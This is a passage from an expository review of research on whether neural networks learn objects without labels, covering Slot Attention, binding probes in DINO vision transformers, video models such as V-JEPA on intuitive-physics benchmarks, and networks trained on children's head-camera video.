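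One response is to give the network separate containers for separate objects. The best-known version is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It works like this:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of features, each marked with its position.
2. The program draws a fixed number of "slots" at random from one shared distribution. Each slot is a list of numbers that is not reserved for any particular object or kind.
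3. The program scores how well each slot matches each location. If m_ik is the score of slot k at location i, the slot's share of that location is e^(m_ik) / Σ_l e^(m_il), where the sum runs over all the slots.
4. Each slot takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, for three rounds in all during training.

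The slots compete because their shares of each location add up to 100%. If one slot scores 2 at the mug's handle and another scores 0, the first gets 88% of that location and the second gets 12%. The first slot then becomes more like the mug, which tends to raise its score on the rest of the mug in the next round.

During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the program combines these into one image. The loss is the pixel error, so training needs no object labels. The decoder draws each slot's part of the scene without information from the other slots, which favours keeping things that vary together in one slot.

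Slot Attention worked very well on simple artificial scenes. Locatello and colleagues compared its masks with the true objects, ignoring the background, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0% for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one. It scored 98.8% on scenes of up to six plain geometric solids, but only 60.4% when an ordinary feedforward network replaced the competition. It did not need colour to separate the solids, scoring 98.5% on greyscale versions, but it scored only 69.4% on flat white shapes against black. On a third set of pictures, one training run in five divided the image into stripes instead of objects, and the researchers left that run out of the average. They also expected the method to have trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures.

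Later systems dealt with realistic images partly by changing what the slots reconstruct. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features that a network trained with DINO computes from the image, instead of the pixels (*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026). *FORLA* (2025) reports that recent slot methods for such images all rely on large pretrained models in this way. Their success is therefore partly evidence about the pretrained network, which may already have largely separated the objects before the slots divide up its features. Newer methods, such as *MUFASA* (2026), still build on DINOSAUR and a related system called SPOT.

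The designer also has to choose the number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) shows that design choices can make a model split one object into several or merge several into one. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, write that existing slot methods are too sensitive to low-level features, which limits how well they represent contours and shapes.

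*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that slots are no longer the best way to find objects. The paper compares slot methods with two general segmentation models on artificial scenes containing 11 to 23 realistic objects. On a measure of how well the masks fit the objects, the best slot method scored 29.9 and the segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7. The paper also found little evidence that slots bring the benefits researchers had hoped for, such as learning from fewer examples. These results are a serious problem for slots as an engineering method. But the segmentation models were trained on images in which the objects were outlined, so their success doesn't show whether a learner can find objects without being shown any.

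### Objects in DINO's attention

Vision transformers have no slots, but their patches do exchange information. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every patch, called a query, a key and a value. If q_i is the query of patch i, k_j is the key of patch j and d is their length, the attention weight is

A_ij = e^(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l e^(q_i·k_l/√d).

Patch i then receives an average of all the patches' values, weighted by these weights. A layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own way of computing the lists. This arrangement does not specify how many objects there are or require a patch to belong to only one.

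In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer with DINO, which matches altered views of unlabelled images. They then mapped how much attention the summary token gave to each image patch in the last layer. The maps followed the outlines of objects, although the training used no outlines or labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made from these maps overlapped the true objects by 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a similar network trained with category labels. Overlap here is the area two masks share as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

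The network trained without labels did better, but the maps mainly separate the subject of a photograph from its background. A map that covers two zebras doesn't show which legs belong to which zebra.

### Do these two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this more directly. They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They took pairs of patches from the same photograph and trained a probe to predict, from a trained network's activity, whether both patches lay on one object. They call this property *IsSameObject*. If x and y are the network's activity for the two patches, their most successful probe computes

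P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where W is a symmetric matrix and b a number, both learned, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies the activity of one patch by that of the other.

A linear probe can only add up a separate score for each patch, which works poorly for judging whether two patches show the same object. Suppose one number in the network's activity is +1 on the left mug and −1 on the right mug. Multiplying the two patches' numbers gives +1 for any pair on the same mug and −1 for any pair on different mugs. Adding them gives 2 or −2 for pairs on the same mug and 0 for the rest, so no single threshold separates the two cases. As expected, the quadratic probe beat the linear one. It also beat a probe that first sorted each patch into a class, such as "car" or "chair", and then compared the classes, so the signal contains more than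 each patch's class.

| Network | What it was trained on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Images alone | 90.2% |
| Supervised network | Images with category labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | Images alone | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | – | 72.6% |

Always answering "different" does so well because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. DINOv2-Large makes about 64% fewer errors than that baseline, and the masked autoencoder only about 14% fewer. A simple rule that answered "same" whenever two patches' embeddings were close enough scored 77.2%, slightly better than the masked autoencoder.

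The best and worst networks both learned from unlabelled images, so labels aren't necessary for a strong signal of this kind, but learning without them isn't enough to produce one. Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective makes the difference, because DINO rewards features that stay the same across views of the same objects. Hiding patches can't be what prevents binding, because DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder both do it. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains that DINOv2 adds a task in which the student network has to match the teacher's features at hidden positions. The masked autoencoder has to fill in the missing pixels. This difference makes the explanation plausible, but the two networks also learned from different collections of images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

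The probe learned what counts as an object from outlines that people drew, even though the network itself learned without labels. The probe's success therefore means that the network's activity contains enough information to recover the human division of a scene, given examples of that division. If the annotators had outlined wheels and doors instead of cars, a probe might have recovered those too.

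Li and colleagues also examined a picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe increasingly distinguished each car from the others. In later layers it started to treat all the red cars as one object, and by the end it largely failed to separate the identical pair. The network seems to represent individual cars for a while and later only the category "car". Li and colleagues suggest that it uses position to separate similar objects and then discards that information. They prove that position must play some role, because two identical patches with the same position code would receive identical outputs from an attention layer.

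To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activity that the probe relies on, at layer 18 of 24, and shuffled it among the picture's patches. They then retrained a simple classifier to outline objects from the altered activity. Its score fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for outlining individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for outlining kinds of thing. DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of the object it actually belonged to, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%.

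The rise in the training loss is the most interesting of these results, because it doesn't depend on a task that the researchers chose. It suggests that binding information helps the network do what it was trained to do. But shuffling any large part of the activity might raise the loss, and the part that the probe uses could contain colour or texture as well as binding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume binding can be cleanly separated from such features, and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

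### Distance, kind and contour

Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, retrained Li and colleagues' probe and measured how its answers depend on distance. For pairs that do lie on one object, the probability that the probe links them is roughly

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

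where d is the distance in patches. In one test on DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. So with every 5.5 patches of distance, the part above the floor c shrinks to about 37% of its previous value. The decay appeared with three kinds of probe and in two collections of photographs. For objects that cover only two to four patches, the probe linked 97.5% of pairs, compared with 61.6% for objects that cover 64 or more.

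Singal accepts that some decay is expected, since neighbouring patches look alike. But the decay still matters to whether the network represents objects, because belonging to the same object is transitive. If one end of a table belongs with the middle, and the middle with the other end, then the two ends belong together. A signal that links each patch to its neighbours but often fails to link the two ends doesn't represent the table as one object, so some further step would have to join the links.

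The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. But it linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as it linked two patches of the whole. This could easily come from the probe's training, because an outline of a mug normally includes the handle. The preprint is by one independent researcher, and its comparison with networks outside the DINO family uses only one layer and one probe per network.

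In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether a network uses continuous contours to work out which patches belong together. They trained probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up. The probes usually became less accurate but stayed far above chance, so contours help, alongside cues such as closeness. The researchers also found attention heads that respond when a curve continues from one patch to the next. Disabling these heads often reduced the probes' accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

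Four-month-olds seem to do almost the reverse, relying much more on common motion than on aligned edges. Still images contain no motion, so a network trained on them has to rely on other cues. It may pick out many of the same objects as an infant using different cues, but its results should then differ from the infant's in cases such as a camouflaged animal that starts to walk.

### Telling two zebras apart

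*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a stricter test, which compares pairs of image patches from one object with pairs from two objects. Both patches in every pair lie on objects of the same category in the same photograph, and the two types of pair have exactly the same distribution of distances and directions between patches. Neither category nor distance can therefore distinguish them. Before this matching, closeness alone ranked a pair from one object above a pair from two objects 79% of the time, where chance is 50%.

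The study trained no probe, but it used about a hundred labelled photographs to choose the most useful attention head in each of eight networks, then tested those heads on other photographs. In DINOv2, comparing the patches' ordinary activity gave the right ranking only 57% of the time, while the attention between the patches gave it 74% of the time. The best attention-based measure was usually how similarly two patches distributed their attention over the picture, which gave 82% in DINOv2. An untrained network was close to chance on a related measure, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

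On this test, the masked autoencoder's attention gave the right ranking 77% of the time, slightly more often than DINOv2's, although Li and colleagues had found little binding in such a network and Singal had found almost none. It isn't obvious why the results differ. An attention head compares two patches by multiplying their activity through a matrix, much as the quadratic probe does, so in principle the probe could have found the same information. The studies used networks of different sizes and prepared the images differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until somebody runs both tests on the same network, we can't conclude that filling in pixels doesn't teach a network to separate objects.

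*Objects as Addresses* also examines where attention goes in an image. Patches on a person's head and torso look different but tend to draw information from the same region. The study calls the average position of that region the patches' address. In DINOv2, addresses alone distinguished different parts of one person from the same parts of two people 94% of the time. When the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a landscape, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by about 1.

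Patches can be grouped by the part of the query that helps set the address. This grouping separated objects of the same category better than SPOT did, scoring 0.62 against SPOT's 0.36 on a version of the index that Locatello and colleagues used. A network without slots can therefore contain a better division into individual objects than one with slots. But the score ignores the background, which the grouping broke into fragments, and the outlines of the objects were imperfect.

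An editing experiment tested whether the head uses this part of the query. In each of 215 photographs, the researchers took a patch on one person and replaced this part of its query with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. On a scale from −1 (all attention on the first person) to +1 (all on the second), the head's average score rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Random changes of the same size left it at −0.49. This part of the query therefore controls where the head takes information from. But later heads that also distinguish individuals continued to favour the first person, so the edit did not change which person the rest of the network assigned the patch to.

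An address identifies an object by its place, but an entity remains the same thing when it moves. Two identical mugs in one photograph can have different addresses because they stand in different spots. If someone swaps them before taking a second photograph, the addresses don't show which mug is which. A learner could tell only by following the mugs as they move, which requires video.

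## Do networks trained on video learn how objects behave?

When someone carries a mug behind a cereal box, a viewer can keep track of it only by assuming that the mug still exists, keeps its shape, and will come out where its path would take it. Psychologists test infants for such expectations by timing how long they look. For a network that predicts video, researchers instead measure its prediction error and treat it as surprise.

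### Prediction error as surprise

A violation-of-expectation test for a network has three steps:

1. The network receives the first frames of a clip and predicts what comes next.
2. A program measures the difference between the prediction and what the clip goes on to show.
3. The researchers repeat this with a second clip, which is identical except that something impossible happens. The network gets the pair right if its error is larger for the impossible clip.

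Guessing gets half the pairs right.

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), by Luis Piloto and colleagues, describes PLATO, a model trained on animated clips of simple objects behaving normally. For every frame, PLATO also received a mask for each object, showing which pixels belonged to that object. It compressed each object into its own short list of numbers and learned to predict how these lists would change. In all five kinds of test, which included solidity and persistence, its prediction error was larger for impossible events than for possible ones. As little as 28 hours of training video was enough for this result. Versions that compressed the whole frame into a single list did much worse. Piloto and colleagues concluded that learning these concepts depended critically on representing separate objects.

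PLATO learned how objects behave, but it was given scenes already divided into objects, so it is closer to the core knowledge hypothesis than to a blank slate. The other versions may have failed because nobody had divided the scenes for them, or because they were poor at learning from undivided scenes.

The clips need careful design, because a network might find some kinds of motion hard to predict whether or not they are possible. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), like its predecessor, IntPhys, therefore uses clips made in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the obstacle. A network whose error was always larger for a change of course would get one pair right and the other wrong, so it would score 50%.

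### V-JEPA

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that had no object masks and predicts representations instead of pixels. The main version learned from about two million videos of activities such as kayaking, cooking and throwing things. The test clips were not among them.

To measure surprise, the researchers gave the trained model C frames, starting at time t, and had it predict the next M:

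S_t = ‖p(f(frames t to t + C)) − g(frames t to t + C + M)‖₁.

Here f encodes the frames the model has received, and p predicts the representation of the later frames. The function g encodes the whole window of frames and keeps only the part for the later ones. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program moves the window along the clip and averages the results.

Impossible events raised this number only slightly. In IntPhys's tests of object permanence, average surprise was about 0.56 for possible clips and about 0.008 higher for their impossible counterparts. Nearly all of the surprise therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a scene, so the possible and impossible clips have to be closely matched.

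V-JEPA identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which shows simple simulated objects, many of them passing behind screens. It scored 66% on GRASP, a larger simulated collection that tests ten properties, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when asked which clip was impossible.

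Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, which flatters every model. But untrained networks had the same advantage and still scored only 51–52% on IntPhys, so this choice can't explain the result there. The researchers then compared five smaller V-JEPA models with twenty untrained networks, property by property. These are the significant gains:

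| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity of motion | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Constancy of shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity of motion | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
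| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP for colour constancy, solidity or collision, or on InfLevel for gravity or solidity. The InfLevel failures mean little, because those clips make sense only to a viewer who has seen an earlier clip introducing the objects, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

The failures on solidity and collision matter more for the question of relations, because both concern what one object does to another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself. V-JEPA did very well on support, which is also a relation between objects. But untrained networks scored 58% on support, which suggests those clips contain some visual cue unrelated to physics.

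### How much video, and of what kind?

The choice of training video made a large difference. Models trained only on Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people doing things like throwing and uncovering objects, scored almost at chance on IntPhys. Those trained on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials, did best. This is a little surprising, since Something-Something seems to show more directly how objects behave, but it is also much smaller.

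The size of the dataset alone can't explain the model's success. When Garrido and colleagues used only 0.1% of the tutorials, or 128 hours, the model still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. They kept total training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video, so the model went through each hour about 2,000 times. The result shows that a learner can get a lot from a small amount of video, but not that it can do so with little training.

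The form of the prediction task mattered less. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered scores by about five percentage points on IntPhys, compared with about twenty on standard action-recognition tests.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a general learning principle can produce an understanding of intuitive physics, so core knowledge does not need to be hardwired. If V-JEPA does have these expectations, that conclusion is right. Because V-JEPA has no slots or masks, it would also show that the need for separate object representations was specific to the versions of PLATO that Piloto and colleagues compared. It wouldn't show that infants learn their expectations the same way.

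### The harder benchmark

IntPhys 2 uses the same method as IntPhys but with much more difficult clips. Its main set has 1,012 clips, in 253 groups of four, and tests permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure). Bordes and colleagues made the clips in a video-game engine, with realistic lighting, shadows and textures. Each clip lasts around ten seconds, and objects stay hidden for longer than in the earlier benchmarks. Sometimes an object goes out of view because the camera turns away.

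| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | A learned representation | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | A learned representation | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | A compressed code for generating video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

Even the models' low scores are inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Guessing at random on all 506 pairs a dozen times and keeping the best score would give about 53.6% on average. The scores of V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 are therefore little evidence that these models do better than chance. V-JEPA 2 probably does slightly better than chance.

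*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for four models. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.52, although its training data included more than 1.7 million hours of video. The model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 0.54. A V-JEPA and a masked autoencoder, both trained on SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras worn by three young children, scored 0.50 and 0.53 respectively.

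The table also weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that predicting in a learned representation is important, which they based on VideoMAEv2's poor results. Cosmos scored 85.4% on IntPhys, even though Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor because its code is designed for reconstructing images. The more important difference may be that Cosmos is trained to predict the future, while VideoMAEv2 is trained to fill in gaps.

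### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

A sceptic could argue that V-JEPA succeeded on IntPhys without learning how objects behave. A learner that expects hidden objects to go on existing should expect this in a kitchen as much as on a bare simulated floor. If V-JEPA's success disappears when the scenery and camera change, the network had probably learned something narrower, such as which visual changes are common in short clips with a steady view.

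A defender could answer that IntPhys 2 tests memory as well as physics. V-JEPA processes 16 frames at a time, so if a ball goes behind a wall and the camera returns several seconds later, the network may no longer have any information about the ball to apply an expectation to. On this view, the network has the expectation, as IntPhys shows, but IntPhys 2 requires maintaining it for longer than the network can.

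Moving cameras can't be the main problem, because the models also scored close to chance when the camera stayed still. Realistic scenery can't be the main problem either, because V-JEPA scored only 52% on the subset with simple environments and colourful shapes. Longer hiding times remain the most plausible cause, and Bordes and colleagues also point to memory. But nobody has yet shown that V-JEPA succeeds on these clips when only the hiding times are shortened.

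The sceptic also has to explain the network's 98% score on IntPhys. Because the clips come in sets of four, a general preference for one kind of ending cannot produce that score. The network's error must depend on how the end of a clip fits with its beginning. This may not amount to an expectation about objects, but it is more than a reaction to unusual motion.

### What does the error respond to?

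If a network's error reflects an impossible event, it should be high where and when the event happens. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches of each clip where the impossible version first differs from the possible one, and measured the error only there. They used Physical Concepts, the collection of clips that Piloto and colleagues made for PLATO.

The original large V-JEPA passed this test reasonably well on continuity, with an accuracy of about 73% for the marked patches compared with 68% for the whole picture. The model trained on SAYCam didn't pass. Its accuracy fell from about 80% for the whole picture to 54% for the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from differences elsewhere in the picture. All four models that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% on directional inertia, the principle that things don't change direction for no reason.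 PLATO had passed on all five concepts, but it had the masks and had trained on similar animations.

A separate experiment gives a much less favourable picture of solidity. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling:

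| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible | impossible |
| Opening | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything for it to land on. In clips with an opening, this made the model look as if it understood that unsupported things fall. In clips with a platform, its average error was higher for an ordinary landing than for a ball that passed through the solid surface. When the researchers used a single error cut-off for "impossible", the model classified 81% of the clips with an opening correctly but only 27% of those with a platform, and it wrongly flagged every ordinary landing as impossible.

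This fits with the earlier V-JEPA, which showed no significant gain on solidity. The error seems to depend mostly on the ball's motion and little on what is underneath it. Hristov and colleagues used only one kind of scene, with a narrow range of cameras and colours, so the result may not hold for other interactions. But it shows why a benchmark that tested only falling and stopping over an opening would be misleading.

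Colour can also affect a network's prediction error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that predicts the effects of actions in small simulated worlds, and reports that its error rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place. Hristov and colleagues found that changing an object's colour raised this network's error too. An abrupt change of colour is arguably also a physical violation. But they also found that the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model fell when they shifted the hue throughout a clip, which left the physical events unchanged.

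### Can the answer be decoded anyway?

A network might represent that an event is impossible even if its prediction error doesn't reflect this. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for such information. They trained the probes on 151 of IntPhys 2's four-clip sets and tested them on another 51. A set counted as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six.

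The most successful probe, which could compare patches across time, got 73.9% of the sets right using VideoMAE and 66.0% using V-JEPA 2. Simple linear probes got at most 51%. So the networks' activity contains a good deal of information relevant to IntPhys 2, even in VideoMAE, which was trained to fill in missing pixels. However, the most successful probe has its own attention layers and was trained on labelled examples of impossible events, so it may have computed part of the answer itself.

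Hristov and colleagues found much less with linear probes on IntPhys 2, correctly classifying 57.9% of individual clips using V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% using VideoMAEv2, where chance is 50%. The two studies scored the probes and divided the scenes differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the results leave it unclear how much a simple probe can recover, especially from the pixel predictors.

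Neither study tested multimodal language models. Newer models have replaced the ones that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what multimodal models can do now.

### Predicting from a single picture

Other recent studies have tested networks by having them generate what happens next instead of judging a finished clip. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical starting pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box rests securely on a table in one picture, but sticks out slightly too far in the other and will fall. A model solved a pair only if it generated the right outcome for both pictures.

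The best model solved 18.3% of the pairs, while random guessing would solve 25%. Scoring below chance doesn't mean that the models had learned the opposite of the truth, because a model that always shows the box staying put would score zero, and Luo and colleagues counted unclear videos as wrong. They also ran a more informative test on ten simulated tasks. Small changes to the picture that crossed the tipping point altered the generators' predictions about as often as changes of the same size that didn't cross it.

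A multimodal language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did much better at responding to the right changes. Across the same tasks, its answer changed in 61% of the cases where the picture crossed the tipping point and in only 15% of those where it didn't. The picture therefore contains information that the generators fail to use. The result also suggests that the near-chance scores of multimodal models in 2025 are out of date, though they came from a different test. But Gemini learned from huge amounts of human writing as well as images, so its success is weak evidence about what a network can learn from raw video.

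When Luo and colleagues told the best generator what would happen, it solved 73.7% of the pairs. It could usually draw the right outcome, but it was bad at predicting that outcome from the picture. Predicting an outcome is different from the ability V-JEPA needs for IntPhys, where an object's earlier appearance is often enough to show that something has gone wrong later. A network could be good at noticing that a mug has vanished but bad at judging whether one is about to tip over.

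### Would a child's view teach more?

Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam to test whether a model learns physics better from video filmed from a child's point of view than from internet video. The model scored 0.50 on IntPhys 2, which they took as evidence that such recordings are not enough for current architectures. They suggested that a learner may also need information about its own actions.

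The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because all four models scored close to chance. If a network trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video also fails a test, the test can't show whether one kind of video is better than another. Training on SAYCam might have helped a good deal with easier clips.

The SAYCam model also had far less training than the one it was meant to match. Xu and Cai found from its released files that it had processed about 467,000 short clips. Garrido and colleagues' models had each processed about 276 million, including the one trained on only 128 hours of unique video. Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA on about 2.7 million clips from BabyView, a larger collection of children's head-camera recordings. It stayed near 50% on Physical Concepts and reached the mid-50s on IntPhys, but it still had only about a hundredth of the training of Garrido and colleagues'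 models. A fair comparison would repeat the children's recordings as many times as the tutorials and then test both models on IntPhys, where their scores have room to differ.

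## Is what a young child sees and hears enough?

Photographers choose what to show in the pictures they put on the internet and how to frame it. In video from a camera on a child's head, a mug may be blurred, half covered by a hand and partly out of frame, and the same few rooms and toys recur for months. These recordings test a blank-slate learner more strictly, because nobody has selected the views that make objects easy to find. Aw and colleagues note that self-supervised networks trained on such recordings have generally done much worse than similar networks trained on curated collections.

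### What the cameras recorded

Most of this research uses one of two collections. SAYCam follows three children, S, A and Y, who usually wore a camera for one or two hours a week. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) lists 194 hours from S (aged 6 to 30 months), 141 from A (8 to 31 months) and 137 from Y (7 to 24 months). BabyView is larger, with about 865 hours in its 2025 version. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 children aged 6 to 30 months in BabyView, while Aw and colleagues count 34 aged about five months to five years.

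These are small samples of a childhood. If S was awake for ten hours a day, his 194 hours cover less than 3% of his waking time over those two years. Neither collection includes the first few months of life, although O'Doherty and colleagues found visual categories in the brain at two months. The video also contains no touch, taste or effort. It shows the child's hand reaching for the mug, but a network given only the video receives no signal that distinguishes a movement the child intended from one that happened in front of her.

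### Pictures from one child

Orhan and Lake trained networks on each SAYCam child's video separately, using five frames per second. They chose vision transformers because these have few built-in assumptions about images. The codes marking each patch's position started at random, so the network had to learn which patches were next to each other. The DINO training method gave the best results.

They then froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places and outlining things in photographs. For each task they used either a method with nothing to train or a single trained layer. They expressed the scores as percentages of those of the same network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of well over a million photographs:

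| Training images | Average score relative to full ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 200 hours of short online clips | 74.5% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |

The networks trained on A and Y scored 66.5% and 64.5%, so the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to one household. The standard errors are about six to eight points, so the order of the four trained networks in the table is uncertain, but all four clearly scored higher than the untrained network.

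S's video has about 3.5 million frames, but it helped only about as much as 130,000 photographs. This is unsurprising, since successive frames are nearly identical and a photograph collection shows a much wider variety of things. Online clips are more varied than S's life, but they helped only a little more than his video did.

The network trained on S's video also grouped some similar categories without labels. When Orhan and Lake averaged its representations of each ImageNet category, the averages for dogs tended to be close together, as did those for vehicles. This grouping was much weaker or absent in an untrained network. The trained network's mistakes were often reasonable. Given a picture of an elephant, it retrieved dogs and primates among the most similar pictures, and given a thatched roof, it retrieved rolls of hay.

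The network trained on the child's video was worse at separating things from their surroundings than the ImageNet network. Its attention spread further into the background, and it did worse when familiar objects appeared against new backgrounds. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner needs to see objects against many different backgrounds. That seems right for a network that matches views of still images. If a mug always stands on the same table, the loss doesn't reward representing the mug separately from the table. But the child can pick the mug up, and the video then shows it moving while the table stays still. DINO doesn't use this motion because it processes the frames one at a time.

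### Putting names to things

A child also hears people talk about what she sees. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested whether a network could learn what words refer to from this alone. They used 61 hours of S's video, which gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One encoder turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training raises the similarity between a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and lowers it between frames and words that don't belong together. The usual loss for this, for pair i in a batch, is

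−log [e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij)],

where s_ij is the scaled similarity between frame i and utterance j. If the true pair has a similarity of 2 and three false ones have 0, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. The network can reduce the loss across the whole collection only by finding words and sights that regularly occur together.

What a young child hears often doesn't match what the child sees. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024) describes a frame in which the child looks at a shape sorter while a parent says "You like the string."

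Vong and colleagues tested the network much as psychologists test toddlers, by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. With frames from S's video and 22 common words, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances, it scored 26.7%, so it had learned from the pairing. With random weights in its visual encoder, it scored 38.0%. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%.

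That comparison makes the child's network look better than it is, because the test pictures came from the same house as the training pictures. On a test of 64 words with pictures of single objects on a white background, its accuracy fell to 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The child's network was above chance on 58 of the 64 words but chose correctly more than half the time on only 16.

A linear classifier trained on labelled pictures of these objects got 90.7% right using the pretrained visual encoder, so the visual features weren't the main obstacle. The network had features that could distinguish a spoon from a bucket, but it hadn't reliably attached the right word to them. Vong and colleagues estimate that, on the frames from S's video, one labelled picture was as useful as at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

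Some of the 22 words, such as "kitchen", "room" and "sand", don't name separate objects. The network compares a word with a whole frame, so it can choose the right picture for "crib" by recognising the bedroom. For some words, though, the image regions that most affected its choice coincided with the object. But the test had no sentences describing a relation between two things. The network also received written words, so it didn't have to work out where one word ended and the next began.

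### Nudging a patch to find an object

Motion is one of the things a child's video contains in abundance, and the Zero-shot World Model of Aw and colleagues makes direct use of it. The network receives the whole of one frame and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, which comes 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to predict the complete second frame:

f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂),

and training minimises the squared pixel error, ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖².

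The first frame already shows what the mug looks like, so the hundred or so patches from the second frame mainly show what has moved and how far. If one patch shows part of the handle slightly further right, the network can reduce its error by predicting that the rest of the mug has moved too. In a test on 100 internet clips, revealing a tenth of the second frame removed 90% of the error on patches that the network never received.

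After training, Aw and colleagues can ask the network about movements that never happened. To find an object in a still picture, their program works like this:

1. It uses the picture as the first frame and selects a small patch, say on the mug.
2. It puts that patch into the second frame a little to one side, as though it had moved.
3. The network predicts the rest of the second frame. If it has learned that the parts of a mug move together, it draws the whole mug in the new position and leaves the table alone.
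4. The program compares this with the network's prediction without the nudge, and calculates how far each part of the picture has moved.
5. Everything that moved more than a set amount counts as the object.

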